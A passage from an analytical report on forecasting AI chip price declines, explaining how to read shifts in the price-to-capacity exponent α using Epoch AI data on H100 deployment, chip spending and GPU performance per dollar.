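A change in α over a single year is weak evidence that the projection has failed, because it may only reflect when a new chip generation arrived. A three-year window that includes at least one new generation is more informative. If α over such a window is below 0.23, the bottom of the 80% range, the central estimate is probably too high. With 2.5-fold annual growth, an α below 0.23 means the price fell by less than 47% in three years.

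The right response to rising prices depends on their cause. An H100 does the same calculations whatever it costs, so a higher price for an existing chip points to scarcity or higher input costs and may reverse. If existing chips stay at the same price but a new generation offers little extra performance per dollar, technical progress has slowed and the analyst should lower α.

Limits on power and finance should show up first in deployment. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a slowdown would be visible early at construction sites. Another sign would be a growing stock of chips bought but not switched on. Epoch AI's reference scenario has the equivalent of 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold, assuming a delay of one quarter.

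Financing could limit capacity growth even if prices keep falling. Buyers spent about $196 billion on the chips in Epoch AI's series in 2025. To keep capacity growing 2.5-fold a year at an α of 0.44, they would need to spend about $930 billion in 2028. If spending falls well short of that, the analyst should recalculate the capacity path before changing α.

A projection can fail when the unit of service changes, even if it seems to be on track. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, memory bandwidth about every 3.3 years and release prices about every five years. Arithmetic per dollar therefore doubled about every two years, and memory bandwidth per dollar about every ten. With capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, α would be 0.38 for arithmetic and 0.08 for bandwidth, so a projection based on arithmetic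 would be too optimistic for work limited by memory bandwidth.

What the price covers can also change. In an earlier Epoch AI series, the cost per chip was the cost of a complete eight-chip server divided by eight, whereas the current series counts only the chip or its module. Joining the two would create a false drop in price, so the analyst should recalculate the older figures on the new basis before fitting α again.
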